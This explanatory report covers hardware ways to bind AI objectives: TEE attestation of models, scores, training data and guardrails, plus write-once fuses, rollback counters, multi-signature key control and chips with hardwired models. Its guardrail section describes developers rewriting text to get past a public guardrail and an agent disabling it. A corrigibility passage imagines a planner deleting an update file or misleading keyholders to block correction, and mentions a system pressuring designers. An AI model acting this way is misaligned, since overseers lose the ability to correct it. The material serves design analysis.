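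2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to a new TEE, the developer sending the model and the auditor sending the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops either side's code from interfering with the measurements. It then publishes a signed statement that contains the score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
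3. **Use.** A third TEE retrieves the earlier statements and loads the model for customers. If the model's hash doesn't match the statements, the TEE stops. Otherwise it answers the customer's question and signs a statement that links the model, its score, the question and the answer.

The last stage would give the hospital what it wants, because the developer couldn't test one model and quietly serve another. It would also protect against mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

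Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU access, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects; a summarisation test that scores how closely a summary resembles a reference; and ToxicChat, which they used to count toxic answers.

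| | Enclave, 4-bit weights | Same number of processor cores, no enclave, 4-bit weights | GPU, no protection, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper's summary gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches the unprotected processor in the table's middle column. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU at the table's prices. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Asad and Grunseid's later measurements of protected GPUs suggest this estimate was too high.

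#### The tested copy may differ from the original

The prototype compressed the model by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. It rounded every weight from 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values, to 4 bits, which allow only 16. This reduced the file from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. The rounding slightly changes the network's calculations, which can alter the next word when two candidates have nearly equal probabilities.

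The protocol allows a developer to audit the compressed copy and serve customers the original, using the preparation statement to link them. That statement proves only that the compression program turned one file into the other, not that the two behave alike. Their MMLU scores of 51.4 and 58.9 per cent suggest that they differ, though compression may not explain the whole gap, because the GPU run also allowed the model a longer text window. The toxicity results are similar, at roughly 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500, but with so few cases the test could easily miss a real difference. Even equal scores would not show that the models behave alike, since two models can fail equally often on different questions.

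The obvious solution is to test the file that customers will use. Schnabl and colleagues note that a protected GPU could run their original model without compression. A developer that still wants to compress its model can have the auditor test the compressed copy, then serve that copy to customers.

#### A benchmark covers only what it contains

An attested score is also only as informative as the test. Suppose an auditor gives the delivery agent 500 randomly chosen payment requests and it stays within the spending limit every time. At 95 per cent confidence, the agent could still fail on up to about 0.6 per cent of similar requests, or 60 in 10,000 such requests. That figure applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If none of the 500 involved a courier who offered to split one shipment into two bills, the score provides almost no evidence about how the agent would respond to that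 offer.

Keeping the test questions secret stops the developer from training on them, but it also stops customers from seeing which situations the test left out. In this protocol the auditor and the regulator agree on the questions, so customers have to trust their choice. The system prompt used in the test matters too, because the same weights can behave differently under another one. A model that behaves well in every tested situation may still behave differently in others because of what it learned in training, and signing the score cannot reveal this.

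### This model has this property

Some claims concern how the developer made a model. A regulator might ask whether a developer trained a medical model only on records that patients had agreed to share. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extend attestation to claims of this kind. They define a property as a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, the property is:

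new model = Tune(old model, training data, settings)

The TEE carries out the operation, hashes everything in the equation and signs the hashes. The same format covers training from scratch, compression, benchmark tests, conversations and statistics about a dataset. A verifier can also combine statements. If one statement shows that model B came from model A and a dataset, and another shows that model B produced an answer, the verifier can trace the answer back to that dataset.

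Training data is hard to verify because it often doesn't fit in the TEE's protected memory. The program instead reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, which the operator can alter at any time. Hashing the data once at the start would miss later changes. Hashing the records in the order they arrive would give a different result for each order, so there would be no fixed value to compare it with.

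The solution is a hash that ignores order. The program turns each record into a large number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. For example, if three records have the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 in any order and the remainder is 6. If the operator replaces the first record with one whose number is 4, the product becomes 140 and the remainder 8. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find a false record that leaves the result unchanged. The program also hashes each record together with its position. Otherwise, the operator could swap records 2 and 900 when the program asks for them, and influence the training through the order of the examples.

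Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Hashing took about 2.5 milliseconds per record, so the relative slowdown depended on how much other processing each record required.

| Task | Without the extra hashing and signing | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
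| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Conversation test with 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Single-prompt test, Llama-3.1-8B | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Calculating word statistics for a large collection of books | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |

The single-prompt test was slow because the system hashed the entire model to prove one answer, which took 27 seconds. A service could avoid this by hashing the weights once at startup. The researchers also checked the protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws, and it found none under assumptions that exclude physical attacks on the machine and side channels (leaks through clues such as timing).

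The statement about the medical model would contain a hash of the patient records, but the regulator couldn't tell from the hash whether there was proper consent to use them. Someone the regulator trusts would have to inspect the records and confirm that they match the hash and are covered by proper consent. Even if the regulator knew which records were used in training, it still wouldn't know what the model learned from them.

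In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted chip. It shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved, and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. These proofs are currently much too slow for large models. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite work in which a single training step for VGG11, a fairly small image-recognition network, took about 15 minutes.

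### This guardrail checked this answer

The most ambitious claim is that a safeguard was operating when an AI system gave a particular answer. Chatbot users normally have to trust the developer about this, because they can't inspect a system whose prompts and settings are treated as trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* proposes a way for a developer to keep its agent private and still prove that a public guardrail ran.

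The developer puts the guardrail in a public program called a wrapper. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent as a secret input, so the measurement covers the guardrail but not the agent. Inside the TEE, the wrapper runs a relay that is the agent's only route to a language model. The relay carries all of the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers and applies the guardrail to them. The TEE then signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer, and users can check both because the wrapper's code is public.

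The researchers built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and post messages for its owner, and ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a language model, classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki searches the web to check factual claims.

#### Tampering tests, speed and cost

The researchers simulated three kinds of cheating, and the user's checks caught every attempt.

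| Tampering | What gave it away | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a random byte of the signed report | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the answer before showing it to the user | Wrong hash | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the researchers implemented attestation correctly. The tests did not include attacks on the hardware or attempts to get harmful text past the guardrail.

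Running inside the TEE increased the time for a Llama Guard check from 0.42 to 0.55 seconds, and the time to generate an answer in the same test from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. A fact check with Loki went from 16.0 to 20.4 seconds. The paper gives an average increase of 34 per cent, which matches the mean of the two increases in the Llama Guard test, but the mean of all four measured increases is 30 per cent. Producing the signed report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took the user about five milliseconds.

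The protected machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the 1.04 cents for an ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The ordinary machine is very small, while the protected one has to be large because the enclave holds the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. A firm that already needed a machine of that size would see a much smaller increase.

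#### How often the guardrail is right

Two numbers describe how well a guardrail detects unsafe content. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags. A guardrail that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only the most blatant case has the opposite problem. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are:

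F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama Guard detected unsafe content in the ToxicChat dataset with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54, which gives an F1 of 0.56. For every 100 unsafe items, it caught 54, missed 46 and wrongly flagged about 38 safe ones. Loki, which detects false claims, did better, with an F1 of 0.76, but still missed about one in five of them.

Each of the 46 missed items could reach the user with a valid proof. The TEE would correctly record that the guardrail checked the text and passed it, even though the guardrail had misclassified it. These error rates come from an ordinary dataset, and a dishonest developer could do more damage on purpose. The guardrail has to be public for the proof to work, so the developer can run a private copy and rewrite harmful text until it passes. The paper gives the example of a financial news agent that gets misleading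 advice past its guardrail and presents it with valid proofs.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system with a similar weakness. One model checks another's answers for private information, and the system signs each verdict. Together with special training and a third model that rewrites flagged answers, this check reduced the success rate of attempts to extract private data to 4 per cent or less, from between 49 and 100 per cent. But a separate program had first marked which items counted as private. If that program missed a name, the checking model didn't check for it and the test didn't count its release as a leak.

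#### Ways around the guardrail

The wrapper may also have flaws. The measurement doesn't cover the private agent, which might switch the guardrail off if it can run its own commands inside the TEE. The paper suggests that the wrapper accept only prompts and similar text from the developer, not executable code.

Both language models in the experiment ran outside the enclave. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from Llama Guard, but the user has to trust OpenRouter to have run that model. Running the guardrail inside the enclave would avoid this problem but require more expensive hardware.

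In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed hash covered the answer but not the question. A developer could take a genuine "Yes, that is safe" from a conversation about a savings account and display it under a question about a risky investment, and the proof would still be valid. The full design prevents this by hashing the question and answer together.

#### The proposed remedy

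*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* recommends that users accept proofs only for guardrails that experts regard as best practice. Researchers would identify these through published studies, shared benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard. Users would rely on the experts' judgement because most can't judge a guardrail's code themselves.

This would stop a developer from choosing a guardrail that approves almost everything and then advertising the proof. It would also tell users roughly how often the guardrail fails. But the best guardrail would still make mistakes. Its code would also be public, so dishonest developers could practise getting past it. The proof is more useful when a program can apply the rule exactly, as with the delivery firm's 200-dollar limit.

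### What each proof leaves unknown

| Claim | What the TEE signs | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| This model and prompt produced this answer (*Trusted Model Environment*) | Hashes of the weights, system prompt, inputs and answer | Whether the answer is correct, and what a secret prompt contains |
| This model obtained this score (Schnabl and colleagues) | The score, with hashes of the model, test program and questions | How the model behaves in situations outside the test, and how the original behaves if the auditor tested a compressed copy |
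| This model came from this training (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Hashes of the data, settings, starting model and finished model | Whether the data is suitable, and what the model learned from it |
| This guardrail checked this answer (*Proof-of-Guardrail*) | The wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer | Whether the guardrail judged correctly, and whether the developer wrote the answer to get past it |

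### Commercial services in 2026

Few customers could obtain any of these proofs from a major AI company in 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS in September 2026. None of the four offered attested inference through the interfaces customers use to reach its models, and none issued a certificate linking an answer to its input and model. AWS, OpenAI and Google had tools for testing models, but these tools did not cryptographically sign the results.

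Anthropic and Google have signed some of the text their models produce while reasoning. The signatures let each company's own systems recognise the text when a customer sends it back in a later request, but outsiders can't use them to verify which model produced the final answer.

Microsoft, which Ansari's review did not cover, may be an exception. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine and publishes a list of approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. A customer could apparently check the first claim in the table. Bicakci mentions the service only as background and did not test it.

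Ansari attributes the gap at the four companies to product decisions, since the technology already exists, and estimates that they could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two or three years. AWS and Google already rent out machines with TEEs on which customers can run their own software. If the delivery firm wanted to prove to its client which model and prompt its agent used, its most practical option would probably be to rent one and run a model with public weights. If it used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic instead, it could attest to its own payment program but would have to take that company's word for which model was answering.

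## Write-once memory and the power to change an objective later

Write-once memory can stop the delivery firm from raising its spending limit if the memory holds something the limit depends on, whereas a signed report can only be used to detect the increase. The firm could store the limit itself, a hash of the limit file, or the public key of whoever may approve a new limit, and this choice determines who can change the objective later.

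### Memory that can be set only once

*Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes an electronic fuse, or eFuse, as a thin strip of metal or polysilicon on the chip. A strong current moves the strip's material until it breaks, and the chip can read an intact strip as 0 and a broken one as 1. An antifuse instead starts as a poor conductor, and a high voltage turns it into a permanent connection. Antifuses are hard to find under an electron microscope. This helps hide a secret key but matters less for a hash or a public key, which anyone may read.

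Mask ROM has no programming step because the factory builds its ones and zeros into the circuit. Every chip of that design therefore holds the same data, and correcting an error means making new chips. Fuses suit values that differ from chip to chip, and a buyer can set some fuses after delivery.

Write-once memory guarantees only that each bit, once set to 1, stays 1, so the number the bits represent can still change. Suppose the firm stores its 200-dollar limit in 16 fuses, as 0000000011001000. Nobody can turn a 1 back into a 0, but anyone who can still program the fuses can break the fuse that stands for 1,024 and raise the limit to 1,224 dollars. The firm could guard against this by storing the number a second time with every bit reversed. Breaking another fuse in either copy would then create a permanent mismatch between the two.

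Chips usually have a separate lock that blocks further writing to write-once memory. *RTFM* (2024) describes the ESP32-S2, a small chip for connected devices, which keeps the hash of a public key in fuses. The developer must set a bit that blocks further writing to those fuses but must not set the similar bit that blocks reading. If reading is blocked too, the chip reads the hash as all zeros and every signature check fails.

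Because such mistakes are permanent, developers may avoid fuses during testing. The prototype in *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023) kept its encryption key in battery-powered rewritable memory. The researchers chose this for flexibility and noted that a production device would need the fuses.

### How the start-up chain works

Write-once memory only has an effect if the machine reads it before running anything else. So when a processor powers up, it first runs boot code stored in read-only memory, and that code checks the next program before starting it.

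Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips, shows the details. Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to its specification, and the description here follows version 2.0, from CHIPS Alliance (2025). The boot code checks new firmware as follows:

1. It hashes the manufacturer's list of public keys, which arrives with the firmware, and compares the result with a 384-bit hash in fuses.
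2. It reads other fuses to make sure that nobody has revoked the key in use.
3. It verifies two signatures on the firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the device's owner.
4. It hashes each part of the firmware and compares the results with a signed table of contents.
5. It compares the firmware's version number with a counter in fuses.

If any check fails, the chip does not run the firmware. A TEE's measured launch, by contrast, runs even a tampered program by default and accurately reports the program's hash.

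The firmware then checks the next program, and so on up the chain. OpenTitan, an open design for security chips, has a similar structure. According to *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), the boot code uses the chip maker's public keys to check a second stage in rewritable flash memory. That stage checks the third and manages key changes.

In the delivery firm's machine, the chain might run from the boot code to the firmware, the operating system and the payment program, which would check the limit file. Every check in the chain has to work. If the operating system starts the payment program without checking it, an attacker can substitute a program that ignores the limit, and the fuses can't prevent this. An error in the boot code remains for the life of the chip.

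### The objective, its hash or a key

The objective itself is often too large to store in fuses. The number 200 needs eight bits, but a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. The fuse entries that CHIPS Alliance lists for Caliptra's boot code range from one bit to several hundred. Fixing a whole model in hardware therefore takes dense read-only memory or dedicated circuits.

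A SHA-256 hash of the same model takes 256 bits, one 500-millionth of the space. The model stays on an ordinary disk, and the machine checks it against the hash before use. An operator can still delete the file, which stops the machine, but cannot substitute another. Even an attacker who could break more fuses in the stored hash would need a replacement file whose hash has a 1 everywhere the stored hash does. About half of the stored bits are 1, so finding such a file would take around 2^128 attempts.

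An elliptic-curve public key in Caliptra takes 96 bytes, while a newer type intended to resist quantum computers takes 2,592. The fuses hold only a hash of the key list, so they need the same space for either type.

| In write-once memory | Bits needed | Who can change the objective on that chip |
|---|---|---|
| The 200-dollar limit | 8 | Nobody |
| A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights | 128 billion | Nobody |
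| A SHA-256 hash of the limit file or the model | 256 | Nobody |
| A SHA-256 hash of one public key | 256 | Whoever holds the private key |
| A SHA-256 hash of a list of five public keys, with boot code that requires three signatures | 256 | Any three of the five keyholders |

The last three rows take the same space but differ greatly in who can change the limit later. With a stored hash of the limit file, the firm can neither raise the limit nor correct a typing error. With a stored key, the keyholder can do both by signing a new file. A fused key that belongs to the firm therefore gives the client across town very little protection.

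Caliptra divides this power between the manufacturer and the owner by requiring a signature from each. The manufacturer's signature confirms that the firmware is genuine. The owner's signature blocks updates the owner has not authorised, but only if the owner has put a hash of its own key in fuses. Otherwise the boot code takes the owner's key from the firmware file, where an attacker could have placed a different one, and the chip only reports which key it found.

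#### Replacing the key

Keys can be lost or stolen, so designers provide spares. Caliptra's list has room for four elliptic-curve keys, with one revocation fuse for each, and the ESP32-S2 has three key slots. An optional setting on the ESP32-S2 revokes a key as soon as a signature check with it fails. This would quickly retire a suspect key, but an attacker who could give the chip damaged files might use the setting to revoke all three keys.

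Whoever can appoint the next keyholder also has some control over the objective. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the chip's creator or the previous owner must endorse a new owner's key, depending on the transfer model. If the delivery firm sold its machine under the model that requires the creator's endorsement, the buyer would need the creator's consent to take control. To find out who can change the spending limit, a client has to ask who can approve a new key as well as who holds the current one.

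### Counters that block old versions

The delivery firm's old December file, with its limit of 500 dollars, still passes a signature check, so an employee who kept a copy could put it back. A counter stored in fuses prevents this. If the January file is version 2 and the counter is set to 2, the machine rejects the December file, which is version 1, despite its valid signature.

The counter can't use ordinary binary numbers, because going from 7 to 8 means changing 0111 to 1000, which would require restoring three broken fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* instead uses one fuse for each step, so the sequence runs 0001, 0011, 0111, 1111. If the power fails during an increase, the count cannot go down, and the chip completes the increase at the next start. The specification recommends storing each bit in three fuses and reading it as 1 if any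 of them has broken, because a fuse is much more likely to fail to break than to break by itself.

Only the chip's boot code breaks these fuses, so an attacker who takes over the operating system can't raise the counter so high that the machine rejects all its legitimate software.

#### Deciding when to raise the minimum

A release has two numbers, its own version and the lowest version the chip should accept from then on. A firm could install version 10 and leave the minimum at 7, so it can return to versions 7, 8 or 9 if the new one has problems. Once satisfied, the firm can raise the minimum to 10. It cannot lower the minimum again, and if it sets the minimum too high by mistake, it has to issue a release with a number at least that high. The current minimum stays in place when the machine is sold second-hand.

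The number of steps is also limited. Caliptra has 128 fuses for its firmware counter, and Microchip's *Holding Registers* describes a commercial chip with a 255-bit counter. At one increase a month, 128 steps would last ten years and eight months. After that, the chip would still enforce the highest minimum but could not block any later version. A fuse counter is also unsuitable for recording individual payments, because a busy firm might use 128 steps in a morning. Protecting the running total against an operator who restores an old copy requires a different kind of counter.

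Caliptra, the CHIPS Alliance's design, includes one fuse that turns off the whole protection. The specification forbids setting this fuse on production devices and recommends that the boot code enforce the ban. Caliptra's attestation certificates include the fuse's state, so a client can check it.

Counters restrict people who have old signed files, but not the keyholder, who can sign version 3 with any limit. To restrict the keyholder too, the firm could store the limit in 20 fuses and write boot code that counts ten dollars for each fuse still intact. Breaking a fuse would lower the limit by ten dollars, and nobody could raise it again.

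### Sharing the power among several keyholders

Requiring several signatures is a more general way to restrict a keyholder. Suppose five people each hold a key, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance over some period of being compromised, whether by theft, bribery or threats. If one of these keys is enough to control the limit and the chip accepts no other, an attacker succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If the chip requires any three of the five, the attacker needs at least three compromised holders:

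P = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The risk falls from 5 per cent to about 0.12 per cent.

Requiring all five signatures would reduce the risk to about one in three million, but a single absent keyholder could then block a legitimate update. If each keyholder is absent 5 per cent of the time, all five are available only 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of the time, so the rule would block about 23 per cent of the updates that everyone wants.

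| Signatures required out of five | Attacker can change the objective | Absence blocks a legitimate update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A three-of-five rule gives equal weight to the dangers of a hostile change and a delay. A group more worried about a hostile change might choose four, while a group that expected to need urgent corrections might prefer two.

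These figures depend heavily on the holders failing independently. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single event that compromises all of them, such as a flaw in the device they all use to store their keys, the risk under the three-signature rule rises to about 1.1 per cent, nearly ten times the original figure. Holders are less likely to fail together if they are in different organisations and countries and use different equipment.

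The calculation also counts every change as an attack unless the holders approve it honestly, so it leaves out the holders' own interests. If three of the five work for the delivery firm, the firm can raise its limit whenever it likes without compromising any holder. The client would be safer if the firm had two keys, the client two and the bank one. Neither the firm nor the client could then change the limit alone, but either could do so with the bank's agreement.

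Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a similar arrangement between countries, which could evaluate each other's models in TEEs that run only code both sides have approved. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

### The case for and against permanence

The argument for making an objective permanent is that somebody may later want to break a commitment. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on chips that check rules about AI development, argues that penalties after the fact may be useless if the violation has already caused a catastrophe. It also says that without assurance that others can't break the rules, each party will worry mainly about who can release more powerful systems first. The memo therefore argues that all parties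 should be confident that none of them has the technical ability to break the rules alone.

An update procedure is also a target for coercion. Yampolskiy worried that a highly capable system might pressure its designers to remove a protection. If the fuses hold a hash of the objective and no update key exists, the designers cannot comply, whether the pressure comes from the system or from a human extortionist.

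But the first version is likely to be wrong. The delivery firm might discover that its file counts refundable deposits as spending, which blocks half its legitimate bookings. Even a correct rule can become wrong as circumstances change. At 3 per cent inflation, 200 dollars will buy in ten years what about 149 dollars buys today, so a permanently fixed limit would steadily tighten.

In AI safety, a system is called corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down, even when its current objective favours carrying on. Storing a key instead of a hash makes correction possible in the hardware, but the system may still have a reason to resist. For example, a planner whose formula counts parcels delivered on time might predict 1,000 such parcels if the formula stays the same and 900 if the operators install one that also counts the couriers' rest. It scores both futures with its current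 formula, so preventing the update scores 100 parcels higher. The planner couldn't forge a signature, but it might delete the update file or mislead the keyholders. In a correctable design, the system should therefore have no control over the update procedure or the information that keyholders rely on.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much of the case for permanence is an objection to changes by a single party. The flexHEG memo calls for rules that decision-makers can change without altering the hardware, through updates signed by several parties. Requiring signatures from three of five keyholders would meet that demand and still allow errors to be corrected. The two sides still disagree about cases where all the keyholders might come under the same pressure or agree to something outsiders would regret, and only a commitment without keys protects against those cases.

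Even then, the fuses bind only one chip. If the delivery firm regrets its limit, it can buy another machine. The commitment binds the firm only if somebody else insists on the original chip, as the bank would by releasing the payment password only to that chip.

### Could values be locked in for millions of years?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The argument is about what would be feasible, not what is likely, and it depends on four premises.

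The first premise is that digital information can survive almost indefinitely. If each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of damage before the next repair, a computer that keeps three copies and goes by the majority reduces the chance of error to 0.03 per cent, and one that keeps five reduces it to 0.001 per cent. More efficient codes do better. Computers can also protect calculations by running each step on several machines and using the most common result. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*.

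This calculation, like the one for the keyholders, assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so Forethought proposes storing copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all. Preserving the data for a long time therefore depends on continual copying rather than on a single permanent chip, though a hash stored in fuses could help to check the copies.

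Forethought also expects future institutions to preserve far more than text. We can't tell what the Bible's writers would have thought about technologies they never imagined, because they didn't record enough of their views. An institution could store an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders, then restart it from its original state whenever a new question arose.

The second premise is that somebody can build AI systems that faithfully pursue the stored values. Forethought acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do this, but thinks a limited version of the problem can probably be solved with enough time. In that version, the systems would need only human-level ability, and they could be slow and expensive if the institution had no competitors.

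The third premise is that these systems, or the institution that runs them, would remain faithful. Error correction does not help, because it cannot prevent "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI system has to learn about a changing world, and its values may shift as it learns. The concepts in the original goal may also stop fitting the world. A machine could preserve the sentence "never spend more than 200 dollars on one delivery" perfectly but have no clear way to apply it once couriers charge by the month.

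Forethought suggests limiting drift by often resetting systems to a tested state, having less-informed copies supervise more-informed ones, and giving several copies the same facts in different orders to see whether they agree. If those methods failed, an institution could forbid the troublesome lines of thought or halt technological progress. These measures might work, but halting progress would preserve the goal by preventing the situations in which its meaning is unclear.

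The final premise is that a dominant institution has military and economic power that nobody can challenge. Otherwise, rivals could destroy the machines that store the values.

Forethought regards the premises about information and dominance as solid and the two about AI systems as less certain. The information premise is well supported, because error correction is well-understood mathematics that engineers already use. The dominance premise is harder to assess, because no institution has ever been that powerful. Write-once memory supports only the information premise, which was already the strongest. A fused hash can show that the stored values are the original ones, but not that any system will act on them.

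Forethought says such stability could be an existential catastrophe if it locked in bad values, though some protection from change might be necessary to preserve basic rights. It finds it plausible that a good institution would resist every change except those from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An institution could also make itself stable for a few decades at first, then extend the period as its members became more confident in their values.

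Hardware can support this gradual approach if designers plan for it. A chip could start with a fused list of keyholders and a block of unused fuses. Once the keyholders were satisfied with an objective, they could write its hash into the unused fuses, then break one more fuse so that the boot code would accept only that objective. A chip that starts with only a hash can never switch to keyholder control, so a group unsure of its objective has good reason to begin with keys.

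## Models built into the circuits of a chip

A model with 8 billion weights is far too large to store in fuses, but a factory can build it into a chip by giving every weight its own small piece of circuit. Software then has no stored copy of those weights to overwrite. Most people who design such chips aim to run models faster and more cheaply, rather than to prevent tampering.

### How a weight becomes part of a circuit

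A neural network multiplies an incoming number *x* by a weight, say 0.375, and adds the result to many others like it. An ordinary chip has general multipliers that accept any two numbers, so it must first fetch the 0.375 from memory. A hardwired chip only ever multiplies by 0.375 at this point, which allows a much simpler circuit, because 0.375 is a quarter plus an eighth:

0.375 × *x* = *x*/4 + *x*/8

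In binary, dividing by four moves every digit two places to the right, and dividing by eight moves it three places. The chip shifts the digits by connecting the wires to different positions, and one adder combines the two results. If *x* is 40, the circuit adds 10 and 5 to get 15. A weight of 0.5 would need different wiring and no adder, so changing the weight means making a different circuit.

The example comes from *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025). Li counts 16 logic gates for this circuit and about 250 for a general multiplier. The typical saving is smaller because the average weight needs more additions than 0.375 does. When Li built 64 multipliers of each kind on a programmable chip, the hardwired ones used 788 logic blocks and the general ones used 1,425.

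However, a hardwired chip needs a separate circuit for each weight, whereas an ordinary chip can reuse its multipliers for one weight after another. Li's complete test network had only 16,384 weights, but the hardwired version needed 15 times as many logic blocks as the ordinary version and did not fit on the programmable chip.

The main gain comes from not having to move the weights. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and an ordinary chip has to read all of it to produce one token. Li puts the energy for this at 2.24 joules in a laptop or phone, which at 20 tokens a second would be about 45 watts just for moving weights. Data centres spread this energy over many customers' requests by using each fetched weight for all of them at once, but each customer still has to wait for the weights to arrive.

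### Taalas's HC1 and the AMD purchase

The Canadian start-up Taalas announced a chip of this kind, the HC1, in February 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model that Schnabl and colleagues used in their audit prototype. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) describes how the chip stores the model's weights, based on the company's patent filing. Each cell of read-only memory has one transistor, and a tiny vertical metal link called a via determines what the chip reads from it. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate, or mask, so whoever draws the masks for the vias sets the weights. The filing does not describe the circuits that do the arithmetic.

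According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip measures 815 square millimetres and has about 53 billion transistors. That is between six and seven transistors per weight, including those used for other purposes.

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's co-founder Ljubisa Bajic reports that the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, as measured in Taalas's own laboratory. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 0.03 seconds. He also claims that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as current systems and uses a tenth of the power. The news site heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second from the company's public chatbot, which supports the speed claim, but it knew of no independent benchmarks. For comparison, heise online lists about 230 tokens a second for an Nvidia H200 GPU running the same model and 1,936 for the chip company Cerebras.

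These comparisons somewhat favor the HC1, because its copy of Llama is less precise. Taalas stored some weights in 3 bits and others in 6, and Bajic acknowledges that this lowers answer quality relative to GPU versions. A second generation, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that HC2 is intended for models of about 20 billion weights.

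Bajic says that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into a chip in two months. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. The first product took a team of 24 people and about $30 million.

On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. It gave inference performance and efficiency as its reasons, and said it would develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. According to the German investor report *AMD-Aktie* (2026), AMD announced on 17 November that the purchase was complete but did not name a price. A Russian news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, puts the price at up to 2.9 billion dollars, of which 1.4 billion depends on later conditions.

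### Three research designs

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture would fill a chip with shift-and-add circuits like the one for 0.375. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that holds the weights in its upper wiring instead. Pai's Ankhdjet is an open-source compiler that turns a published model into a memory layout a factory can print.

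| Design | Where the weights are | What existed when its designers described it | What stays rewritable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Read-only memory cells, set by two masks | Working commercial chip | Adapters, working memory |
| Hardwired-Neurons | Four upper layers of wiring | Full layout and simulations | Working memory, table of word vectors |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | Logic gates and the wires between them | Calculations and small tests on a programmable chip | Everything on the host computer, including the choice of each token |
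| Ankhdjet | Links in read-only memory cells | Two small layouts, submitted for manufacture | Working memory, table of word vectors |

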